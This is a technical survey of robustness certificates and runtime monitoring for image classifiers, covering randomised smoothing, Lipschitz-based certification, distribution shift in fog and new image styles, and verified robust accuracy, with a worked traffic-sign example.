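# Robustness certificates and runtime monitoring as evidence about deployed AI systems

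## What a robustness certificate says and what a decision history contains

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model gives the same output for every small change to one particular input. Runtime monitoring means recording the decisions a system makes in use and having a program check the record as it grows. Both serve as evidence that an AI system is fit to rely on. Developers usually compute certificates before release, on a held-out test set, which contains examples not used in training. The record of decisions begins only after release and covers decisions on inputs that no tester chose.

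Most research on certificates concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. An example is a small imaginary classifier that reads traffic signs for a car. Its input is a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, represented as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. It computes a score for each of ten labels, such as "stop" or "speed limit 80", and outputs the label with the highest score.

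### Adversarial examples and local robustness

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks built for certification, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the subject to two research groups that independently found the same weakness about a decade earlier. A deliberate change to an input, too small for a person to notice, can make a trained classifier err. The altered input is called an adversarial example. For instance, a driver would still see a stop sign in an altered image, but the classifier would label it "speed limit 80". These changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance, so ordinary testing seldom reveals them. Researchers proposed defences and others broke them with better attacks, so a defence that withstood every known attack could still fail against a new one. A proof that covers all changes up to a stated size would rule out successful new attacks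 within that size.

The property in question is local robustness. A model F is locally robust at an input x, for a distance e, if it gives x′ the same label as x for every x′ within distance e of x:

$$\|x' - x\| \le e \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for all } x'.$$

A common choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in the 3,072 numbers. A distance of 0.24 allows one colour value of one pixel to change by about a quarter of its range, or all 3,072 values to change by about 0.004 each, roughly one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. It does not allow for a sticker across the sign. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, mention an experiment in which patches made a vision model read stop signs as speed-limit signs, and they concede that such a small distance cannot cover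 even a simple rotation of the image. They defend the narrow definition as a minimum requirement, and add that nobody can define "looks the same to a person" precisely enough to prove anything about it.

The certified radius of an input is the distance within which its certificate holds. One family of methods shows plainly where such a number comes from. Suppose the designers built the network so that its scores, taken together, never move further than L times the distance the input moves. L is the network's Lipschitz constant. A movement of the scores can narrow the gap between two of them by at most √2 times its own length, so the label cannot change within

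$$\text{radius} = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

If L is 1, and an image scores 2.10 for "stop" and 1.76 for the runner-up, the radius is 0.34/1.41, or about 0.24. A wide gap between scores is not evidence of robustness unless L is known, though people tend to read it as confidence. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network gave the image a gap of 10.2 but changed its label at a distance of about 0.07. A network with a controlled L had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

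### Certifiers

A certifier takes a model, an input and a distance e, and either issues a certificate or refuses. It is sound if it never certifies an input whose label can change within distance e. A complete certifier refuses only when it has found an adversarial example. An incomplete certifier may also refuse because it ran out of time or because its method was too coarse to find a proof, so the stop-sign image may be robust even if such a certifier refuses it.

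Complete certification takes a lot of computation. For the common types of neural network, the problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method that solves all cases can become extremely slow as the network grows. Mangal and colleagues cite complete or near-complete tools that needed up to five minutes per image on a small network and finished on at most 80% of the images. Most certifiers in practical use are therefore incomplete. Some are also probabilistic. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote, and its certificates hold only with a stated probability, commonly 99.9%.

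Soundness is proved for exact real numbers, but a certifier is a program that rounds them, so its certificates can be wrong. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others formally checked a certifier, compared it with a published implementation, and found exploitable flaws in the published code. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples lay inside that radius. A standard way of estimating L approaches the true value from below, and since the radius is a gap divided by L, stopping the estimate early makes the radius too large. As with any other software result, the reliability of a "proof" in this field depends partly on who has checked the code.

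Even a valid certificate does not establish that the label is right. If the sign classifier labels a dirty stop sign as a speed limit sign by a wide margin, the certifier will correctly certify that the wrong label is robust. Checking whether the label is right requires ground truth, the correct answer for the input, which the certifier is never given.

### From one image to a share of the test set

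Developers can use a certifier during training, after training, or once the system is in use. In certified training, they build the check, or an approximation of it, into the quantity that training optimises, so that the network learns wide gaps as well as right answers. After training, they can run the certifier over the held-out set and count how many images pass. In use, the system can run the certifier on each image as it arrives, so speed matters much more on the road than it does for the held-out count. If an image fails the check, the system can abstain, returning no prediction and leaving the decision to a person or another component.

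The count after training produces the figure that most papers report, verified robust accuracy. For a test set d of n images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, and a certifier C set to distance e, Mangal and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{VRA}(F,d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x_i)=y_i \ \text{and}\ C(x_i)=1\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the model labels the image correctly and the certifier passes it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sign classifier has 500 test images, 450 taken by day and 50 by night. It labels 460 correctly, and 375 of those also pass the certifier, so its verified robust accuracy is 375/500, or 75%. This figure is an average over the sample and does not describe the robustness of any single image.

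The figure also can't be interpreted without the distance it was verified at. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained one of the strongest certifiable classifiers on CIFAR-10, adding extra generated images to the training set. It labelled 92.7% of the test images correctly. On the same test images, the same network's verified robust accuracy was 81.7% at a distance of 36/255 (about 0.14), 68.6% at twice that distance and 55.8% at three times.

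Behind the test set stands the test distribution, the source from which somebody drew the images. The true verified robust accuracy is the average over that whole source, and 500 images only estimate it. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error. If the images are independent draws, then for any margin t

$$P\big(|\text{measured} - \text{true}| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2},$$

where the e on the right is the mathematical constant and not a distance. Set the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and n to 500. Then t = √(ln 40 / 1000) ≈ 0.061, about 6 percentage points. The measured 75% thus puts the true share between roughly 69% and 81%. With 10,000 images the margin would shrink to about 1.4 points. The bound needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which is its great convenience, but it does need independence. Twenty frames from one drive past one sign are not twenty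 independent draws.

Mangal and colleagues prove that the true share, the model's verified robust accuracy, is a lower limit on its accuracy under attack. They assume that any two images with different correct labels lie at least 2e apart, and that a change of size e never alters the correct label. The limit then holds however an attacker changes images drawn from the test distribution, within distance e. A test against known attacks gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack may lower accuracy further.

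### Three claims that sound alike

Three different claims are easy to confuse. "This image has a certificate" is a mathematical statement about one function and one point, and it stays true as long as nobody changes the model. "75% of test images are correctly labelled and have a certificate" is a statistical statement about a source of images. "The system will behave well on the road" is a forecast about deployed inputs, the ones the system receives in actual use, and about everything else in the car that acts on the label.

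In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that robustness at particular points does not establish robustness at all points. Any classifier with real-valued inputs that gives at least two different labels must switch between them somewhere, and inputs arbitrarily close to the switching point get a different label. Their simplest example is trained on five numbers and switches label at about 0.6946. The training point 0.7 is robust for distances below about 0.0054, but the point 0.6946 is not robust for any distance. Anyone who checked only the training points would call the model robust. They conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile.

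That is too strong as a verdict on a single certificate, because their proof doesn't change the stop-sign image's radius of 0.24. It also matters whether inputs near the switching point ever occur. If natural images of different signs lie well apart, as Mangal and colleagues assume, a classifier can keep its boundary in the empty space between them. But the two critics are right that a sampled result depends on the assumed source of inputs, and that a distribution makes some inputs unlikely without ruling them out.

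### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the test distribution and the deployment distribution. It has two main forms. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. It also lists other causes, including a camera that has started to blur, more fog than the designers planned for, and a test set that left out scenes too dangerous or costly to photograph. In concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes. For example, if a classifier's task is to report the rule a road sign represents, and a road authority attaches a new rule to an old sign, the previously correct label becomes wrong even though the image is identical.

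Covariate shift changes p(x), the probability of meeting input x, and concept shift changes p(y|x), the probability of answer y given x. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) makes the same distinction for clinical data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) defends writing the answer as a probability on the ground that real data contain label noise and hidden causes, which a single fixed answer per input cannot represent. For example, a distant traffic sign that is a grey smudge at 32 by 32 pixels may be a 30 or an 80, and two careful people may label it differently.

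A covariate shift can lower the sign classifier's 75%. Suppose that 360 of the 450 daytime images were right and certified (80%), but only 15 of the 50 night images were (30%). Now the car goes to a delivery firm that does half its driving after dark. If the two rates hold, the share in use is half of 80% plus half of 30%, or 55%. That is far outside the interval of 69% to 81%, but Hoeffding's inequality still holds, because it applied to a source with one night image in ten. The certificates also remain valid. They would remain valid under a concept shift too, but that shift would lower the share by making stable answers wrong.

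### The decision history

Once the car is on the road, it produces a different kind of evidence, a decision history. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) defines a decision as an input together with the model's output, and studies finite sequences of decisions, (x₁, z₁) to (xₙ, zₙ). A decision history is such a sequence, in the order the system produced it. In practice, each entry also needs a time and the version of the model. Without the version, nobody can tell whether two nearly identical stop signs received different labels because the model is fragile or because it was updated between Monday and Tuesday.

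A runtime monitor is a program that reads the decision history as it grows and reports violations or estimates. It can check input-output robustness, the requirement that similar inputs receive similar outputs. This resembles local robustness, but a certificate covers every image within the radius, including images no camera will ever take, while a monitor compares only images that actually arrived. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes the same restriction for monitors that look for unequal treatment of groups, which receive input-output pairs one after another from a single run. Before release, a tester can alter an image and query the model again, but a monitor that only reads the record cannot choose its inputs. It needs no access to the model's internals, however, and its reports always concern inputs the system received in deployment.

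The history usually lacks ground truth. The car's log records that the classifier output "speed limit 80" at 14:07, but not which sign was on the pole. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) compiled monitoring difficulties from three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They report that correct labels for inputs in use often arrive late, cost too much or never arrive. They also found that logs tend to be scattered over many machines, so even assembling the sequence of inputs and outputs may take work.

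Without correct labels, the firm can still compute what share of last month's images would pass the certifier, count how often the classifier answered "stop", and find near-identical frames that received different answers. It cannot compute accuracy or verified robust accuracy until people label some of the images. If they label 500 picked at random from the month's record, Hoeffding's inequality again gives a margin of about 6 points, this time for images from the month's actual driving.

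## Certified image classifiers tested on fog, frost and new image styles

The estimate that the sign classifier's certified share would fall to 55% assumed that its rates for day and night images would each hold on the road. The delivery firm could not make a similar estimate for fog, because its test set contained no foggy images. It would have to collect some and run the certifier on them. Researchers have run such tests on public image collections. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, used images corrupted by fog, frost, blur and noise, and concluded that certified models were not ready for deployment. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, used images in unfamiliar styles and concluded that certified robustness carries over. Both groups certified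 with randomised smoothing, and it is hard to judge their disagreement without knowing how that method calculates a certified radius.

### How randomised smoothing computes a radius

Randomised smoothing starts from an ordinary network, the base classifier f, and builds a second classifier g from it. The noise is Gaussian: each of an image's 3,072 numbers receives its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For an image x, g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x:

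$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\delta) = c\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the certifier samples. In the common settings, which both groups used or came close to, it first classifies about 100 noisy copies and picks the most frequent label. It then classifies 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many receive that label. From the count it computes p_A, a lower limit on the label's true probability, by a method that errs at most once in a thousand times. All remaining copies might belong to a single rival, so the upper limit on the runner-up is p_B = 1 − p_A. If p_A is not above one half, the certifier refuses. Otherwise the radius is

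$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. When p_B = 1 − p_A, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The formula works because the clouds of noisy copies around two nearby images overlap, so the base classifier f cannot label most of one cloud "stop" and hardly any of the other. In the worst case, f assigns "stop" only on the side of the first cloud that faces away from the second image. Even then, the probability of "stop" at an image a distance r away is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). This bound falls to one half at r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so "stop" keeps its majority at any smaller distance. The argument holds for any network design and any image.

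Suppose the makers of the sign classifier smooth it with σ = 0.5. On a clear photograph of a stop sign, p_A is 0.9, and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. On a foggy photograph of the same sign, the network classifies fewer of the noisy copies as "stop", p_A is 0.6, and the radius is 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.13. Both certificates are valid, but the average radius over a test set of clear photographs is a poor estimate of the average over the foggy images the car receives.

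The same holds for the certified share at a fixed radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that this share is the proportion of correctly classified images whose p_A is above a threshold, Φ(R/σ). For a radius of 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.69. The clear stop sign counts towards the share and the foggy one does not, although both are classified correctly. A shift that lowered every image's p_A from 0.9 to 0.6 would therefore reduce the share to zero without causing any errors.

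### The theorem behind the test-set figure

Mangal and colleagues give a short proof that verified robust accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, a result they call post-training certification. An attacker takes an image x from the test distribution D and adds any change δ whose length is at most e. The model earns a point if its label for x + δ is the correct label for x + δ. Since a change of this size never alters the correct label, the model earns the point whenever it gives x + δ the correct label of x. Now let the attacker pick the worst δ for each image. If the model labels the untouched image correctly and a sound certifier passes it, no allowed δ can change the label, and the point is safe. Give the model nothing for all the other images, even though it may get some of them right. The average of the safe points is the verified robust accuracy, so

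$$\mathrm{VRA}(F, D) \le \mathrm{Acc}(F, D')$$

for every distribution D′ that such an attacker can produce from D.

The proof assumes the 2e gap between images with different correct labels. It also assumes that correct labels stay the same within distance e, that the certifier is sound, and that every attacked image starts as a draw from D. Randomised smoothing is sound only with high probability for each image, which weakens the limit slightly.

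Images taken in fog are no longer draws from D. Thin fog that raises every colour value by 0.1 moves a 32-by-32 image a distance of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. That is more than eight times the clear stop sign's radius of 0.64, so an attacker confined to changes within that radius could not have produced the foggy image from the clear one. The theorem therefore gives no limit for foggy driving. It applies again if D is redefined as the distribution of foggy images, but the developer must then measure verified robust accuracy on them. Heavy fog may also close the 2e gap, because halving the contrast of two photographs halves the distance between them.

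### Fog, frost and contrast

The 2021 experiment measured how far the average certified radius falls, counting an image with the wrong label as zero. Sun, Mehra and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with three methods from 2019 and 2020, all of which add Gaussian noise to the training images so that the base classifier learns to classify noisy copies. They certified with σ = 0.25. To imitate deployment, they used CIFAR-10-C, a public collection of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity.

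The 15 kinds of damage fall into three groups by spatial frequency, which is how quickly the damage varies from one pixel to the next. The high-frequency group contains pixelation, JPEG compression and three kinds of random noise. The middle group contains four kinds of blur and an elastic distortion. The low-frequency group contains fog, frost, snow, and changes in brightness and contrast, whose effects spread smoothly over large parts of the picture. The networks kept most of their average radius on high-frequency damage but lost up to about 55% of it on low-frequency damage at the highest severity.

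Results vary a great deal between kinds of damage within the low-frequency group. The middle column below shows results for plain training with Gaussian noise, and the last column shows results for the proposed remedy.

| Images certified | Gaussian training | FourierMix with consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged CIFAR-10 | 0.461 | 0.535 |
| High-frequency group | 0.435 | 0.521 |
| Middle group | 0.353 | 0.473 |
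| Low-frequency group | 0.301 | 0.384 |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.517 |
| Frost | 0.347 | 0.432 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.275 |
| Contrast | 0.137 | 0.220 |

With Gaussian training, brightness reduces the average certified radius by 5%, frost by 25%, fog by 59% and contrast by 70%. "Weather" is therefore too broad a category for a safety claim, because a firm that had certified its classifier on frosty images would still know little about its robustness on foggy ones.

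Sun, Mehra and colleagues trace the weakness to the training noise. Most of the energy in a natural photograph lies in slow variation (low frequencies), such as a sky that shades from light to dark, and very little lies in fine grain (high frequencies). Gaussian noise has the same energy at all frequencies, so it changes the fine grain proportionally far more than the slow variation, and the network learns to ignore fine grain. To check this, they added a single wave pattern of length 4 to every test image and certified again, repeating the test across the whole range of frequencies. For all three training methods, the average certified radius stayed below 0.3 at low and middle frequencies and was high at high frequencies.

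A second cause may be that fog shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels while the certifier adds as much noise as before. If fog halves those differences, the noise becomes twice as large relative to them, so certifying the foggy image at σ = 0.25 is roughly as hard as certifying the clear one at σ = 0.5. Extra brightness leaves the differences mostly intact, which would explain why it does so little harm.

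The group argues that the damaged images were not simply too difficult, because networks trained to resist known attacks kept a high accuracy on all three categories of damage. This establishes that the images remained recognisable, but it is weaker evidence against smoothing, because accuracy and radius respond differently to the same drop in p_A. If p_A fell from 0.9 to 0.74 on every image, the average radius would halve and accuracy would not change.

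Easy images also dominate the average radius, as Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) show in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens a radius by 0.7σ, as much as raising it from zero to 0.76. Their extreme example is a classifier that gives every image the same label, so on a test set with two equally common classes it is always wrong about one of them. With 200 noisy copies per image and σ = 1, it still reaches an average radius of 0.913, compared with 0.909 for a classifier with p_A = 0.9 on every image. They recommend that researchers publish the whole distribution of p_A. A loss of 55% in the fog results could come from many images losing their correct label or from easy images becoming slightly less easy, and the average alone can't distinguish the two.

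The proposed remedy, FourierMix, splits each training image into waves, randomly alters their strength and position, reassembles the image and blends it with shifted or rotated copies. Training also penalises the network when its answers differ between altered versions of one image. Together, FourierMix and this penalty raised the average radius on foggy images from 0.187 to 0.275. The penalty contributes much of this gain, since a simpler consistency penalty without FourierMix reached 0.235, and FourierMix without any penalty reached 0.220. The average radius on undamaged images also rose, so fog still reduces the improved network's average radius by about half. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, damage of all kinds reduced the average radius from 0.600 to 0.256 with Gaussian training, and from 0.750 to 0.397 with FourierMix and the penalty.

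These figures come from older networks. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the best results now come from placing a denoiser, a separate generative network that removes the added noise, in front of the classifier. The denoiser misestimates how much noise to remove, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on, a problem called covariate shift. Training the classifier on these flawed images improved certified accuracy on three standard datasets. The test images were clear, so the result does not show how the newer systems would perform in fog.

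### Unseen styles and an unseen hospital

Alhamoud and colleagues tested certified classifiers on new image styles without degrading the images. They used PACS, a collection that shows the same classes of object as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained a network on three styles, certified it on the fourth, and repeated this with each style held out in turn. When they used smoothing to certify against pixel changes, the average certified radius was only about 6% lower on the held-out style than on the training styles. They found a similar pattern for certificates against rotation, scaling and other geometric changes.

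Alhamoud and colleagues' explanation is that tolerance of noise, once learned, works on new styles too. Without noise in training, the network labelled only 24% of heavily noised pictures correctly in familiar styles and 21% in the unseen one. Training with noise raised these figures to 86% and 69%. That leaves a gap of 17 or 18 points between familiar and unseen styles, which is hard to reconcile with an average radius that falls by 6%. The way they define the average may account for part of this. They describe it as the average over correctly classified images. Taken literally, this leaves out the pictures that the new style pushed into a wrong class, whereas the fog experiment counted such pictures as zero. Their curves also use whichever noise level gives the best result at each radius, a choice that a deployed system cannot make after the fact.

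The designs also differ in their training and test images. The 2021 networks learned from one kind of clean photograph, while the style networks learned from three kinds of picture that have little in common except shape. A network that must recognise a horse in a painting, a cartoon and a photograph cannot rely much on texture, which is what changes most in a sketch. A sketch is also crisp, with strong contrast, whereas fog removes information that the classifier needs and leaves the certifier's noise as strong as before. The two results are therefore compatible, since certified robustness can survive a change of style after varied training and still shrink when the images contain less information.

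The same group trained a network to find tumours in tissue images from four hospitals and certified it on images from a fifth. Despite this variety in the training data, certified accuracy fell about four times as much as in the experiment with styles, even though pink-stained tissue from two hospitals looks far more alike to a lay person than a photograph and a cartoon do. A standard numerical measure of visual similarity did not predict the losses either. By that measure, photographs were the style furthest from the other three, yet networks trained without photographs had a slightly larger average radius on them than on their training styles when certified against small movements of the picture. A developer therefore cannot infer from the familiar look of a few images that the certified share will hold at a new site.

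*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) later tested a colour change that would look trivial to a person. The network had to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In the training images each group mostly had its own colour, red or green, and in the test images the colours were swapped. Standard smoothing reached an average radius of 0.07 and an accuracy of 21%, compared with 0.37 and 72% on digits without colour. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the network had evidently learned the colour instead of the shape. Some of its wrong answers may even have had valid certificates.

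Qiao and colleagues explain that a wrong label reduces the radius to zero here, and that conflicting clues shrink it by lowering p_A even when the label is right. They train the network on several sets of images in which colour predicts the label with different reliability, for instance 90% in one set and 80% in another. They penalise the network for using clues whose reliability varies between sets, then apply smoothing to its internal representation of the image. At σ = 0.12, the average radius on images with swapped colours rose from about 0.05 to 0.25. On real images, it rose from 0.12 to 0.23 for a collection of faces and from 0.12 to 0.21 for one of everyday objects. The gain depends on having training sets that differ in the feature that later shifts, because the penalty would not have discouraged the use of colour if colour had been equally reliable in all of them.

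A more recent paper, *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026), changes the noise instead of the training. It argues that noise of equal strength in every direction suits worst-case attacks but fits natural variation poorly. Its method stretches the noise along the directions in which real images near x differ from one another, so the certified region extends further in those directions. This should help with variation already present in the data. If the data contained no fog, however, the method would have no way to find the directions in which fog changes an image.

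### Guarantees for a shift of known size

All these experiments measure one shift after somebody has collected the images. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove a limit that holds in advance for every shift up to a given size. They measure size by the Wasserstein distance. Imagine turning the test distribution into the deployment distribution by moving each image to a new position. Many such plans exist, and each has an average distance moved. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average that any plan can achieve:

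$$W(D, \tilde D) = \min_{\text{plans}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,d(x, \tilde x)\,\big].$$

If half of the images move by 0.2 and the rest don't move, the distance is at most 0.1. The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around D is the set of all distributions within a distance ε of D.

The model in their theorem adds noise to each image once and classifies the result, without taking a vote. Its accuracy on D and on any distribution in the ball then differs by at most ψ(ε), which for Gaussian noise is

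$$\psi(\varepsilon) = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. The proof extends the overlapping-clouds argument from one image to a population. If an image moves a distance d, the share of the noise clouds around its old and new positions that doesn't overlap is at most ψ(d), and the chance of a correct answer can't change by more than that share. Across the population, the average chance of a correct answer therefore changes by at most the average of ψ(d), taken over the plan that moves images the least on average. Because ψ is concave (it curves downwards), this average is no larger than ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε).

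With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, ψ is about 0.08, so a model that is 90% accurate on the test distribution keeps at least 82%. With ε = 1, accuracy could fall by 68 points. For fog that moves every image by 5.5, the lower limit on accuracy is practically zero. Kumar and colleagues therefore replace pixel distance with distances suited to particular changes. For colour, for example, doubling the red values is a step of length 1, however many pixels it affects. They obtained useful lower limits on accuracy for CIFAR-10 images under changes of colour balance, hue, brightness and saturation. One version of the model, which picks a colour channel at random, had a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.

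The guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the shift. No image's correct label may change, because such a change counts as an infinite distance. All images must change in the chosen way and no other, so a limit for colour does not cover colour combined with blur. For most of these limits, the user must also know ε, the size of the shift, because the theorem uses it to calculate the maximum loss of accuracy. Measuring ε from the car's records is difficult because they do not contain a fog-free version of each foggy image. Comparing one batch of photographs with another does not solve this, because even two batches from the same source are far apart in pixel distance. Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future work.

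Their limit also differs from a certificate because it covers accuracy over a whole population and gives no assurance about any single stop sign. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, November 2026) makes a similar trade to save computation, since running a large network thousands of times per image often takes too much computation in use. It trains no new network but replaces the full certifier with a shorter test, which is tuned on a calibration set, a sample of unlabelled images set aside for the purpose. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, full smoothing ran the network 2,000 times per image and certified 70% of the images. The shorter test ran it 51 times per image, 50 of them to choose the label, and approved 56%.

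The quicker test can approve an image whose label an attacker has changed. The guarantee is that, on average, this happens for at most a chosen share of future inputs. In that experiment, the limit was 5% and the measured share was 2.3%. The guarantee requires that the images, before any attack, come from the same source as the calibration set. If the firm calibrated on clear days, the guarantee doesn't cover images taken in fog. A full smoothing certificate would still hold for a foggy image, so switching to the quicker test to save computation makes the check depend on the image distribution.

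### The same training with another seed

Even without a shift, a network's certified share can depend heavily on the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the random order of the training examples. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, changing only the seed and stopping each network when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then tried to certify every network on the same 100 test images with a solver-based certifier, allowing five minutes per image. They measured distance by the largest change to any one pixel.

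The accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a distance of 0.007, the networks were certified on 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Accuracy thus gave almost no indication of which networks had a high certified share. When the experiment was repeated with networks that had to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, the certified share varied less, with a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points depending on the distance.

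Le and Cao compare this spread with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, including LipNeXt. The largest gain was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that such gains are unconvincing. They are right to criticize the missing intervals, but their comparison probably overstates the problem. Their ten networks were trained in the ordinary way, to give right answers, with nothing to control the radius. Most of the surveyed gains come from methods that train for robustness, and the spread across seeds may well be smaller for those methods. The 28.9-point figure also comes from the distance at which the networks differed most. At distances of 0.006 and 0.008, the standard deviations were 22.3 and 20.5 points.

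A developer might respond by training ten networks with different seeds and keeping the best. To test whether networks that do well on some images also do well on others, Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and compared each network's certified counts on them. On the digits, the correlation was at least 0.966, so the best networks on the first half were also among the best on the second. On the Mars images, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the distance, and a high rank on one half was sometimes a poor predictor of rank on the other.

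However, fifty images is a small test set, and random variation in which images are chosen can by itself move a certified share of 60% by about 7 points. The Mars networks typically differed from one another by no more than that. The weak correlation may therefore reflect the small halves as much as any real instability. Both halves also came from the same source, so the experiment did not test whether a lucky seed would keep its advantage in fog or with a new camera.

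If the firm retrains the sign classifier with foggy photographs added to the training set, the weights change and the old certified share no longer applies, even on clear images. The firm can legitimately retrain ten networks and choose the best, since a certificate concerns one particular network. But the chosen network's score on the images used to choose it will tend to be too high, so the firm needs fresh images, including foggy ones, to measure the certified share of the network it installs.

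## Classifiers that run the certifier on every input they receive

No test set will exactly match next winter's driving, however many fresh images the delivery firm collects. The firm can avoid part of this problem through inference-time certification, which means running the certifier in the car on every camera image and acting only on answers that pass. This requires a certifier that keeps up with the camera. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) describes a network with the check built in.

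### An extra output for "abstain"

The check uses the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input moves. Leino and colleagues start from a separate constant for each score and then refine this to one for each pair of labels. Let j be the label with the highest score and i any rival. The constant K_ij limits how fast the gap between their two scores can change, so over a distance e the gap shrinks by at most K_ij × e. Label j therefore stays ahead everywhere within distance e if

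$$\frac{f_j(x) - f_i(x)}{K_{ij}} > e \quad \text{for every rival } i.$$

The network makes this comparison by computing one more score, for the answer "abstain":

$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{i \ne j}\big(f_i(x) + K_{ij}\,e\big).$$

This is the highest score any other label could reach if it gained everything the top label might lose. The network then outputs the answer with the highest score, as usual. If that answer is a label, the label has a certificate.

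Suppose a new version of the sign classifier uses e = 0.14 and gives a clear photograph the scores 2.10 for "stop", 1.76 for "yield" and 1.50 for "no entry", with all other labels far behind. The constant is 1.4 for "stop" against "yield" and 4.0 for "stop" against "no entry". "Yield" could reach 1.76 + 0.20 = 1.96, and "no entry" could reach 1.50 + 0.56 = 2.06. The score for "abstain" is the higher of these, 2.06, which is below 2.10, so the classifier answers "stop". The certified radius is 0.15, the smaller of 0.34/1.4 and 0.60/4.0, so "no entry" determines the radius even though "yield" has a higher score. On a foggy photograph, the score for "stop" falls to 2.00 and the others stay the same. The classifier now abstains, although "stop" still leads every other label by at least 0.24.

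The extra output separates regions with different labels, which would otherwise meet, by a strip where the classifier gives no label. Leino and colleagues call the result global robustness. If the certifier checks each image at distance e, two images within 2e of each other never receive different labels, though one or both may receive "abstain". When both images receive labels, their midpoint lies within e of each, and each image's certificate fixes the label at the midpoint, so the two labels must agree.

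If two images in the decision history are less than 0.28 apart and were labelled by the same version of the classifier, they therefore have the same label. A runtime monitor that searched the history for near-identical images with different labels would find none within that distance unless the software or its arithmetic was faulty.

This check is of little use with an ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10, at a distance of 36/255 (about 0.14), one such network labelled 85.7% of the test images correctly, but none of them passed the check. Leino and colleagues therefore train the network with "abstain" as an answer that is always wrong, which favours wide gaps and small constants. The resulting network labelled 77.0% of the images correctly, and 58.4% were both correct and certified. LipNeXt, the 2026 network described earlier, raised the share both correct and certified to 81.7% at the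 same distance.

### Why the check is fast

A network is a chain of layers, and each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor, its spectral norm. Multiplying these factors gives a limit for the whole network. For example, three layers with factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 have a combined limit of 1.5. None of these numbers depends on the image, so the developer computes them once, after training. In the car, the check adds only a few multiplications and comparisons to the computation of the scores.

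Leino and colleagues ran their Lipschitz check on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of every image, took 36,845.5 seconds on the same images, or about 3.7 seconds each. An earlier method that calculates bounds for each image separately took 2,515.6 seconds. Solver-based certifiers also handle each image separately and can take minutes to search for a proof. Of these methods, only the Lipschitz check is fast enough for a camera that delivers ten images a second.

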